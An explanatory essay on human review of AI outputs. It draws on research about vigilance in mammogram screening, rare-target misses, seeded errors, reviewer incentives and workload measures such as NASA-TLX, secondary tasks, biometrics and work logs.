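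Another possible explanation is that different people read long and short sessions. Suppose one expert always recalls 5% of women and stops after 50 cases, while another always recalls 3% and continues to 200. If they read equally many batches, the combined rate falls from 4% in the first 50 cases to 3% after that, although neither expert has changed. To rule this out, the researchers looked separately at sessions of at least a given length, so that the same sessions supplied both the early and the late cases. Recall rates and reading times still fell. Cases that experts had put aside for later did not affect the results.

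### A threshold that moves

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that, as a session went on, the experts wanted more evidence before recalling a woman and spent less time searching each image, while their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue stayed about the same.

Raising the threshold for recall normally means missing more cancers. An expert who catches 80% of cancers and wrongly recalls 4.7% of healthy women, the rate at the start of a working day, has a *d′* of about 2.5. If *d′* stays the same and the threshold rises until the expert wrongly recalls only 3.5%, the rate late in the day's first session, the expert will catch only about 76% of cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English experts avoided this loss because they recall women so readily. The first women they stop recalling have only the faintest signs, and almost none of them have cancer.

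That may be right, but the English data don't rule out a loss. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 with every five further cases, with a margin of error from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded from the 10th case to the 200th, this is a fall in the odds of about 7%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%. "No significant decrement" is accurate, but a screening programme would want to know about even a 7% fall.

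Norwegian records show a fall of about that size. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches?*, adjusting for time of day and day of the week.

| | Early in the session | 200th case |
|---|---|---|
| England: women recalled | 4.66% | 3.24% |
| England: average time per case | 73.7 seconds | 55.1 seconds |
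| Norway: healthy women flagged | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Norway: cancers found per 1,000 readings | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Norway: share of cancers caught | 88.6% | 84.8% |

"Early" means the first cases in England and the tenth in Norway. The Norwegian share of cancers caught leaves out those that both radiologists missed, so the true share is lower.

The results from the two countries differ less than the papers' conclusions do. In both, people flagged fewer women and worked faster as they went on, and the number of cancers found fell by an estimated 7% in one and 10% in the other. A rising threshold for flagging could explain both falls. Norwegian radiologists' median reading time dropped from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 at the 150th, but Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for only 17% of the drop in cancers found.

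Time may not fully explain the Norwegian fall, however. The first three cases in a session contained almost twice as many cancers as cases after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that when queues were long, coworkers pointed out suspicious mammograms so that someone would read them first. They left the first three cases out of their main analysis, but any tip-offs further down the list would still make early readings look better than late ones. The Norwegian data had no backwards readings to check this.

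Fewer false alarms spare women anxiety and save hospitals money, but a few missed cancers could outweigh these benefits. A reviewer of AI outputs whose threshold for flagging errors gradually increases would also have fewer false alarms and finish sooner. A manager would think the reviewer was becoming more efficient, and could not tell from the number of flags alone whether the reviewer was missing more errors.

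### What readers gain by setting their own pace

Unlike Mackworth's observers, mammogram readers can look at an image for as long as they want, and a tumour stays visible while they look. They can also stop when they feel tired. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues consider both likely reasons for the difference from laboratory results.

A study of 22 airport baggage screeners gives some support for letting reviewers decide when to stop. One group worked for the usual 20 minutes, while the other could stop at any point up to an hour. Researchers added images of fake threats, a form of seeded error, and the two groups detected similar shares of them. Screeners who chose when to stop also felt more engaged. But when bags arrived quickly, detection got worse over time. Self-pacing may therefore protect people only while the workload leaves them some choice.

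The freedom to stop also limits what the mammogram study can prove. A session reached 200 cases only because the expert felt able to carry on. Comparing early and late cases within long sessions removes differences between sessions, but the experts in all of those sessions had still chosen to continue. The study therefore doesn't show that an employer could order reviewers to work for three hours and get the same results. "Without a break" is also a loose description, because under the main definition, an expert who left for a 15-minute coffee counted as working continuously. The pattern was similar when the researchers counted gaps of more than ten minutes as breaks.

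Breaks seem to partly reset an expert's recall threshold, causing more false alarms until the expert settles again. Experts started with a recall rate of about 5% after at least eight hours away. After a break of 20 minutes or more, they restarted at 4.7%, although their rate had been much lower just before the break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read several batches in a row, up to 200 cases, with few interruptions and breaks when they choose. After the original trial, the team had suggested batches of up to 60, according to Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study*. Both figures reflect the range of the researchers' data, not a point at which readers became worse.

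A compulsory break every 20 minutes could also be a poor idea because it can interrupt reviewers partway through an item. A lawyer halfway through a contract, for example, would have to remember which definitions they had already checked. It is probably better to let reviewers take breaks between items when they want to, and to make sure the queue allows it.

### From mammograms to generated text and code

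A radiologist reads a mammogram in about a minute to answer one question. Someone checking AI-written reports may finish eight in a day and look for dozens of kinds of mistake in each, so the work has no real equivalent of a radiologist's 200th case. If the reviewer gets tired, it might happen within a single report, so that they check the figures on page 3 but only skim those on page 40.

Speeding up is also riskier with text than with medical images. Experienced readers can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second whether a medical image contains something abnormal, and this first impression directs the rest of their search. This may explain why experts could spend 25% less time on each case with little loss in performance. A quick look at a contract can give an impression of its style but is less likely to reveal a missing clause or a wrong date, and AI-written text usually makes a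 good first impression whether or not it is correct.

The English experts also worked under unusually good conditions. They had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, they regularly compared their results with their colleagues' results, and a second expert read every case. They judged each image without seeing a machine's answer, whereas a reviewer of AI outputs starts with the answer, as the pathologists did in their second round. The closest match in AI review is probably trained people checking a long queue of short, similar items, such as product descriptions or moderation decisions, at their own speed.

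The coding experiment gives a little direct evidence of how review of AI outputs changes over a session. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, the opposite of a vigilance decrement. But they had seen the results of their earlier work by then and were probably learning what to look for. The session was also far shorter than a working day.

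A recent failure seemed to matter more than time. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the pattern holds in larger studies, how recently a reviewer saw the AI make a mistake may affect their checking more than how long they have been working.

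## What happens when errors are rare

The coding experiment suggested that people check more carefully just after they have seen the AI fail. Reviewers of a very good system seldom see it fail, so their checking may get worse as the system gets better. Psychologists have studied a similar problem for two decades, mostly with pictures. They have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the *prevalence effect*.

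Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and about 30% when only one display in 100 did.

Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, because people who know they are in a study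 may look harder.

### Stopping sooner and wanting more evidence

Someone searching a bag for weapons decides whether each object is a weapon and when to stop looking and pass the bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading theory in which each decision has its own threshold. The *identification threshold* is how much evidence a person wants before calling an object a target. The *quitting threshold* is how long they search before concluding that nothing is there.

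After hundreds of harmless bags, the screener expects the next one to be harmless too. They stop searching sooner, so they may never look at the weapon. If they do look at it, they need stronger evidence than they did at the start to call it a weapon. Both changes cause more misses and fewer false alarms.

Eye-tracking studies support the first part. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, radiologists never look at the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss. Boredom may also contribute, as it does in underload. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared how 60 people searched for rare and common targets and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

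Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's thresholds for reporting a target were 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare than when they appeared about half the time. Their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. The effect was about as strong in professional searchers as in novices. The 1.8 figure may be too high, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

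Some of this shift makes sense. Suppose an output has a feature that is ten times as common in wrong outputs as in correct ones. The chance that this output is wrong is 17% if 2% of all outputs are wrong, but about 5% if 0.5% are. A reviewer should be less willing to flag it in the second case, unless missing an error does more than 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed cancer may well do that much harm, and so might a missed dosing error in an AI-written prescription.

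### A better system with worse review

The invented example below compares two AI systems whose outputs take three minutes each to review.

| | Older system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 20 | 5 |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 14 | 1.5 |
| Errors that slip through | 6 | 3.5 |
| Review time per error caught | 3.6 hours | 33 hours |

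Reviewers caught a much smaller share of the errors, but fewer errors slipped through. Even if reviewers of the better system caught nothing, only 5 errors would slip through, compared with 6 before. A falling catch rate is therefore no reason to go back to the older system. However, 50 hours of review now prevent 1.5 errors instead of 14, and the organisation has to decide whether that is worth the money.

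The improvement depends on the volume staying the same. If the organisation responds to the better system by producing 2,000 outputs, 7 errors get through review. The remaining errors may also be worse than the ones that went away, for instance if the system now fails only on unusual cases.

Each kind of error is also rarer than errors in general. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed a game in which players searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 2% of an AI system's outputs are wrong, and the mistakes divide evenly among 20 kinds, each kind appears in 0.1% of outputs. However, the players had little practice at recognising the rarest items,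 while a lawyer may recognise a kind of mistake immediately even after years without seeing it.

It is also unclear what "rare" means for a long document. If 2% of the claims in AI-written reports are false and each report makes 100 claims, the average report contains two false claims. None of these experiments shows whether the error rate per claim or per report would shape a reader's expectations. The findings apply best to short outputs that are either right or wrong.

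### Why several reviewers can share a mistake

Organisations often have several people check the same item, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail when what they are looking for is rare. In both of its studies, people sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others.

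The first study reanalysed laboratory data from students. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students did worse than one student alone. Voting corrects occasional individual mistakes but amplifies mistakes that most of the group tends to make. If everyone is equally good and votes independently, and each person misses 30% of targets, a majority of three misses 21.6% and a majority of seven misses 12.6%. If each person misses 51.1%, those majorities miss 51.6% and 52.4%.

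The second study was a field experiment with 290 participants on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two-thirds of the images each person saw represented real work and came without answers, and 20% of these showed blasts in every group. Participants got immediate feedback on the other third, and their results on those images decided who won the prizes. Epping and colleagues set the share of blasts in this feedback stream at 20% for some groups and 50% for others. They also had some groups say yes or no to each image and others give the probability that it showed a blast.

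People whose feedback stream contained 20% blasts missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. Those whose stream contained 50% blasts missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the real work was the same. Voting helped the first group somewhat, but nine people voting yes or no still missed 28% of the blasts.

For the groups that gave probabilities, Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to correct those probabilities, by the formula

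ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β,

where *p* is the original probability, *f* is the corrected one, and α and β come from comparing people's answers with the truth. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.1, a group average of 30% becomes 56%, and the image changes from a pass to a flag. Correcting each person's answers separately made matters worse with the 20% stream, and individuals then missed about 60% of the blasts. Correcting the group average as well cut the misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

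A company could copy this method for moderation decisions or other short, repeated judgements if it had a supply of items with known answers. The method would be hard to apply to a report that can be wrong in dozens of ways. The participants also judged the images without an AI system's suggestion, and reviewers who see the same suggestion are probably even more likely to make the same mistake.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every item whether they were right made the prevalence effect larger, probably because people learn from the feedback how rare targets are. People who see a stream with many targets learn that targets are common, which would explain the DiagnosUs results. People who review AI outputs seldom find out right away whether they were right, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate the prevalence effect in their work.

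### What a reviewer believes about the error rate

Reviewers also form an idea of the error rate from a system's reputation, or from what a manager tells them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how this belief should affect the time spent checking. Suppose a draft contains at most one error, and a reviewer who keeps looking takes κ minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes to deal with later if not. The reviewer who wants to minimise the total time should check for

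V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†) minutes, where q† = κ ÷ (c − R).

*q* is the share of drafts that the reviewer believes are wrong, and q† is the share below which checking isn't worth the time. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%. A reviewer facing a 20% error rate should check for 15.8 minutes, and one facing 2% should check for 4.3. Both reviewers then let through errors in 0.85% of drafts. In this model, a better AI system saves time without reducing the errors that get through, until it is so good that checking is no longer worth the time.

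Wrong beliefs about the error rate do more damage. A reviewer who thinks the rate is 2% when it is 20% also checks for 4.3 minutes, and misses errors in 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many as if the rate really were 2%. The reviewer looks faster, but the extra errors waste more time than the short checks save. Lijo puts the net loss at 33.5 minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would waste only about 7 minutes.

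Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. A Claude model checked short briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up the true ones. With a true error rate of 30%, no brief went out with a wrong figure when the prompt gave the correct rate, compared with 22.5% of briefs when the prompt gave the rate as 3%. With the 3% prompt, the reviewer corrected the wrong figures it looked up just as well, but it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. It also tended to check everything or nothing, rather than reducing its checks gradually as in the theoretical model. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified helped little.

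A similar experiment with people would be easy to run, and worth running before managers tell reviewers that a system is "99% accurate", since that figure may come from easier cases than those in the queue.

### Paying for attention

A manager usually can't see how carefully a reviewer checks outputs, but can find out whether the approved outputs were right and pay the reviewer based on that. Bastani and Cachon (2025) showed that keeping people attentive this way costs more as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends this result.

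Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and always finds the error, and the employer pays a bonus for every correct output. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread collects 98% of the bonuses. Checking earns only the other 2%, so it is worthwhile only if the bonus is more than $50. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong, the bonus must be more than $200, and the employer pays it on nearly every output.

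Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, including random spot checks and bonuses for a good overall score, the required payment keeps growing as errors become rarer, though it may grow more slowly under some rules. They propose paying reviewers to correct *seeded errors*, known mistakes that the employer places among the real items. If 5% of outputs contain one and the reviewer earns $25 for correcting each, careful checking earns $1.25 per output on average, however accurate the AI is.

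The theory assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, but many also care about their patients, their reputation or being sued. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data using assumed formulas for effort, and did not observe real reviewers. Their model also leaves out false alarms. An employer who paid only for catches would give reviewers a reason to flag almost everything, so the employer would also need to charge them for flagging sound outputs.

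Rewards and pledges have had mixed results in helping people find rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others, but rarity still affected performance more than reward did. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) asked participants to sign a pledge. The pledge reduced the prevalence effect in a search for letters but not in a search for cancer in mammograms.

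### Making errors less rare

Several obvious remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forcing people to wait before answering, filming them and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2007 helped: short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms.

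Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was. With this seeding, students found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays and raised hardly any more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, seeding raised the share of targets found from 68% to 76%.

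But the benefit depended on the seeds resembling the real targets. When students looked for both Ts and Os and every seed was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested this was because seeds drew people's eyes towards things that looked like the seeds. Seeding AI-written reports with wrong dates might therefore make reviewers better at spotting wrong dates but not at noticing a missing clause. Becker and colleagues caution that their letters were far simpler than real targets, and that varied seeds from one broad category might help more widely.

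Many countries already require airports to use software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of bags and tells the screener afterwards that they were fake. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the software detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having a second person read the images.

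Changing only what reviewers believe takes less effort, but it has drawbacks. Kunar and colleagues gave people false feedback saying that they had missed cancers. Participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. An employer who lied to reviewers about their mistakes would probably lose their trust once they found out.

The invented better system from earlier produces 5 errors in 1,000 outputs, so raising the share of errors to 5% takes about 47 seeded ones. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes a little over two hours, and writing them might take eight. Suppose reviewers now catch 50% of the real errors instead of 30%, which is one more error, and their false alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%. The 20 extra false alarms add five hours of work if each takes 15 minutes to resolve. In total, the organisation spends about 15 hours to catch one more error. This is far less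 than the 33 hours it was already spending per error caught, but it may still be too much for product descriptions.

Copying the full DiagnosUs design would add much more work. With one known item for every two real ones, reviewers would check 500 extra items, half of them wrong, for every 1,000 outputs. That would increase reviewing by 50%.

Seeded errors also take work to maintain. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people have corrected, since these look natural. But the supply shrinks as the system improves, and old mistakes may not resemble those of a new version. Invented mistakes are easier to produce but may be easier to spot, and if they are, the catch rate on seeded errors will overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. Someone also has to check that every seeded error has been removed before the document reaches a client.

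## Measuring a reviewer's workload

Seeded errors show that a reviewer is missing mistakes only after the reviewer has started missing them. A measure of workload might give an earlier warning if workload rises before accuracy falls. Researchers measure workload by asking people about it, giving them a second task, recording signals from their bodies, and examining records of their work. These measures often disagree, and none of them counts missed errors.

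### Asking the reviewer

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. A high performance rating usually means the person thinks they did badly.

Suppose a reviewer spends an hour checking AI-written replies to insurance claims and then rates the work from 0 to 20 on each of the six scales of the NASA Task Load Index. In the full version of the index, the reviewer also chooses which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload.

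| Scale | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 14 | 5 | 70 |
| Physical demand | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Performance | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Effort | 13 | 3 | 39 |
| Frustration | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 60 | 15 | 196 |

The simplest score is the average rating, 60 ÷ 6 = 10, which becomes 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The weighted score is 196 ÷ 15, or about 13.1, which becomes 65 on the same scale. Some studies use only mental demand, temporal demand and effort, which would give this reviewer a score of 72.

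The same hour of work can get three different scores, depending on the version of the workload measure. Gong and colleagues' review of health-care studies treats 10 points as the smallest difference that matters, so a company that switched versions could see a large change in its workload score even though the work was the same. Other studies add up the ratings instead of averaging them. In one simulation, eight psychiatrists' ratings totaled 461 without an AI note-taker and 25 with one.

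The psychologist Fred Paas devised a single question about mental effort with nine possible answers, from "very, very low" to "very, very high". A reviewer can answer it in seconds, so an organisation could ask it several times a day. The answer doesn't show whether the effort came from difficult items or a tight deadline.

Reviewers rate their workload from memory after the work is done, so one score for an hour can hide ten frantic minutes. They also use the scales differently, so one reviewer's 6 may be another's 8. Comparing each reviewer's ratings with their own earlier ones avoids some of this problem, but it doesn't help with a reviewer who skimmed everything and truthfully reports that the work was easy.

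### A second task

Researchers can estimate workload by adding a simple second task and seeing how much worse people do on it, since a demanding main task leaves less attention for anything else. Studies of distracted driving often use the detection response task, in which a person presses a button whenever they notice a signal. Slower presses and missed signals suggest a heavier load.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used this method to study people reading code. Twenty computer science students each read six pieces of Java code, about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, they could ask the chatbot Gemini for help on a second screen. They then answered four questions about the code without the chatbot. Throughout, a small motor on the arm or shoulder buzzed every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button on their thumb each time.

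Students reacted 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with AI. The gap was 12.7% while they read the code and 6.9% during the questions, when the chatbot was no longer available. Their answers were equally good in both conditions, averaging 3.2 out of 4, and their NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly.

White and colleagues think the students were doing two jobs at once, reading the code and managing the chatbot. They suggest the effect lasted while students answered the questions because those who had leaned on the AI understood the code less well. That is possible, but the quiz scores don't show it. About half of the scores were perfect, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

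Some of the extra load may also have been worthwhile. Several students said they compared the AI's explanation with their own reading, which is what a reviewer should do. A slower reaction shows that a person has less attention to spare, but not whether they are using the attention they give to the review well.

The method responds within seconds, but it interferes with the work. Typing makes it harder to respond with the button, so White and colleagues excluded the periods when students were typing. Including them would have given an estimated slowdown of 13.5%. Reviewers would also feel about 900 buzzes in an hour of work. An organisation might accept that for an afternoon to compare two review screens, but is unlikely to accept it every day.

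### Signals from the body

Bodily signals don't require a person to stop and answer questions, and some change within a second or two. But each also responds to things other than mental effort.

| Signal | Usual change with mental effort | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Pupils widen slightly | Light from the room or screen |
| Brain activity, from electrodes on the scalp | Slow "theta" waves strengthen and "alpha" waves weaken | Muscle and eye movements |
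| Heart rate variability | The gaps between heartbeats become more even | Stress, movement, breathing |
| Skin conductance | Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better | Surprise, worry, heat |
| Blinking | People blink less while reading something demanding | The type of task, since listening can have the opposite effect |

Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded all of these except pupil size. Sixty computer science students in Bari and Copenhagen each did two 20-minute programming tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. The Copenhagen site had no wristbands, so the heart and skin data came only from the 34 students in Bari.

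Two of ten measures differed between students working with and without AI. With AI, students had a lower ratio of theta to alpha brain waves during the first task and blinked more often during the second. Both changes suggest a lighter load, but neither appeared in both tasks. Whether a student had AI, which task came first and the interaction between them together explained only about 2% of the variation in the theta-to-alpha ratio. Differences between students explained much more.

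A single workload reading would reveal little about one reviewer. Even a reliable signal would not show why the load was low. A reviewer who has stopped checking may be thinking less, as may a student who lets ChatGPT write the code, and on a manager's dashboard either could appear to be coping well.

Employers would also have to persuade staff to wear the sensors. Burelli and colleagues point out that recording blinks with a webcam is less intrusive than recording brain activity with electrodes, though many reviewers might object to the webcam too.

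### Traces of the work

Most review software already records when a person opened an item, what they changed and whether they approved it. Collecting these records takes almost no extra effort and doesn't interrupt reviewers, but the times and clicks are hard to interpret.

Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 American emergency departments that introduced an AI system for drafting clinical notes from recorded conversations. Clinicians chose when to use it and did so for 8.6% of about 315,000 notes. With AI they typed 722 fewer characters per note but spent about as long editing. The median difference in editing time was 10 seconds more with AI, and the margin of error ran from a minute less to a minute and a half more.

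The editing clock started at the first keystroke or cursor placement after the draft was ready and stopped when the clinician signed. It excluded any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. So if a physician read a note closely for two minutes before touching the keyboard, that time would not be counted.

Kashiouris and colleagues also excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, since they considered those times implausible. This is a sensible way to remove faulty records, but in a study of reviewers, a zero might mean that somebody signed a note without reading it, which the organisation needs to know.

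*Approval rates* and *override rates*, the shares of outputs that a reviewer accepts or changes, are also hard to interpret. If a reviewer's override rate drops from 4% to 2%, the AI may have improved, the reviewer's threshold for overriding may have risen, or the reviewer may have stopped checking.

Override rates also take a long time to show a change. A reviewer who checks 40 outputs a day and overrides 2% of them makes about four overrides in a working week. Even if nothing has changed, about a quarter of weeks will have two or fewer by chance. The manager would need months of data to be confident that the rate had halved. Time per item gives 200 measurements in the same week, so it can show a change much sooner.

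### When the measures disagree

Psychologists use the term *dissociation* when measures of the same work give conflicting results. In the Java experiment, for example, students reacted more slowly with AI but didn't report a heavier workload. White and colleagues conclude that people don't accurately perceive the effort of using AI.

That may be true, but the two measures weren't equally precise. The button provided 8,048 reactions, while each student filled in only six questionnaires, which could easily have missed a small rise in perceived workload. Students also answered the questionnaire after the quiz, which they always took without AI, so some ratings may reflect the quiz more than the reading.

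Dissociation can also arise when both measures are right. Someone who tries harder because of a bonus may find more errors and feel more tired. In the emergency departments, clinicians' NASA-TLX scores fell by 40 points out of 100, although editing time didn't change. The drop could be real, because editing time excluded the time clinicians had spent composing their own notes, which is the work the AI took over. But only 25 of the 329 clinicians answered the survey before the rollout and 15 afterwards, and they were mostly different people, so the drop may instead reflect who replied.

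The Java and ChatGPT studies also seem to conflict, since the first found a heavier load with AI and the second a lighter one. This is probably because ChatGPT took over some of the writing, while Gemini gave students an explanation to read on top of code they still had to understand. Reviewing is closer to what the Gemini students did, but neither study is a close match because no student was asked to find mistakes in an AI's output.

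### Workload among clinicians

The broadest evidence on AI and workload comes from health care. The review by Gong and colleagues covers 2,885 health professionals in seven countries, and 13 of its 21 studies are about AI systems that draft clinical notes. Clinicians who used these systems generally reported a lower workload and less burnout.

Gong and colleagues could combine only two or three studies for each result. Ratings of effort were 1.29 standard deviations lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.16 lower. The estimate for mental demand was the same size, but its interval ran from 3.64 lower to 1.07 higher. That interval is wider because the two studies of mental demand disagreed more, and because the review's method makes intervals about 6.5 times as wide as a standard method does when there are only two studies. This method is a reasonable way to avoid reading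 too much into two small studies.

The combined odds of burnout were about half as high with AI. The review estimates that in a new hospital the odds could range from 94% lower to almost four times as high. Most participants were volunteers who adopted the technology early, and most studies had no control group.

AI systems that read images or raise alerts had mixed effects on workload. A system that predicts sepsis in children raised clinicians' NASA-TLX scores from 43 to 57. Radiologists using AI to help find prostate cancer reported no significant change in workload, even though their reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, at least for complex cases. A decision aid for massive blood transfusions lowered scores from 64.5 with paper instructions to 57.1. Gong and colleagues contradict themselves about a fourth tool, a children's guideline app, saying in one passage that it halves mental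 demand and in another that it doesn't lower it.

This pattern plausibly arises because a drafting system removes writing, while an alert gives a clinician something extra to check. The explanation is unconfirmed because no study in the review measured the burden of verification with a validated instrument. A rating of the whole job could fall even if checking became harder, as long as the clinician saved more effort on writing. Researchers could test for this by asking clinicians to rate the checking separately.

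### The "brain fry" survey

Burnout scales can also miss the mental fatigue that reviewing causes. Researchers quoted in ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* distinguish burnout, which is mostly emotional and physical distress, from acute mental fatigue, which comes from overusing attention and working memory. They call the fatigue that people get from AI tools "brain fry". An employee might feel less burnt out because AI has taken over the dull tasks, but still be mentally exhausted after an afternoon of checking its work.

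The term "brain fry" comes from a *Harvard Business Review* article by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. It draws on a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers by researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, the same survey that linked oversight to fatigue and a mental "fog". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the main question was whether people had ever had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" that exceeded their cognitive capacity. Among those who used AI, 14% said yes.

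Anyone who answered yes to the question also had to agree that AI was the cause and that their use of it was excessive. Because the question used the word "ever," one bad afternoon counted the same as a daily problem. The 14% is therefore not an estimate of how many workers are overloaded at a given time.

The comparison between jobs is more relevant to reviewers. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, reported 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload than people whose work needed little. If the low-oversight group had averaged 2.5 for mental effort on a five-point scale, the high-oversight group would have averaged 2.85.

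The survey took place only once, so it can't show that oversight caused the difference. People with a lot of AI to oversee may have had more demanding jobs to begin with, and one of the researchers told Axios that brain fry was affecting people seen as high performers. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, BCG's summary, says only that AI tools "may be causing" exhaustion. BCG also advises companies on adopting AI, so it has some interest in the problem, though this is no reason to assume that the answers are wrong. To test whether oversight is the cause, researchers could survey the same people before and after their oversight work increased, or assign the extra work at random.

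Workers in the survey who had experienced brain fry also reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, according to iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026). But people can report only the errors they know about. Reviewers usually don't notice when they miss a mistake, so a survey is least able to count the errors that matter most in reviewing.

### Feeling overloaded and missing errors

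Burelli and colleagues compared the students' NASA-TLX ratings with the quality of their code. Neither the average of the six ratings nor the mental demand rating predicted who wrote better code. Students who reported high effort tended to write worse code, probably because those who struggled had to try harder. This is only indirect evidence about catching errors, since the students were writing code, but it gives little reason to treat a workload score as a substitute for accuracy.

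How tired reviewers feel may not reflect how well they are reviewing. A reviewer may be tired because they checked every figure, or relaxed because they are approving whatever arrives. Finding out which reviewer catches more errors requires items with known answers, such as outputs with seeded errors.

For daily use, the most practical choice is probably to combine time per item with Paas's question at the end of each session, since the two measures are more useful together. Each reviewer's figures should be compared with their own usual figures for the same kind of output.

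| Time per item | Reported effort | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Rising | The reviewer is working harder to keep up |
| Rising | Rising | The items are harder, or the reviewer is tired |
| Falling | Rising | The reviewer is hurrying |
| Falling | Falling | The items are easier, or the reviewer is checking less |

The first row may be the most valuable, because nothing would look wrong from the logs alone. This reviewer may have little capacity left, like an air traffic controller who has used up their ways of coping but has not yet made an error. A manager is most likely to welcome the last row, but it should prompt someone to recheck a sample of the approved items.

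Both measures become less reliable if managers use them to judge reviewers. A reviewer with a target for minutes per item can leave a document open without reading it, and one who fears looking weak will report moderate effort every day. To get honest figures, an organisation could let reviewers see their own results first and give managers only the team's. It could then use the figures to decide when to change the workload, but not in appraisals.

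## Adjusting the load while the reviewer works

Preventing hurried approvals means adjusting a reviewer's load during the shift, because a manager who shortens next week's queue acts after the approvals have gone out. *Open-loop* adjustment follows a prediction made in advance. For example, a rota might give reviewers easy items after lunch whether or not they are tired. *Closed-loop* adjustment responds to measurements of the reviewer at work, for example by holding back new items when they start to rush.

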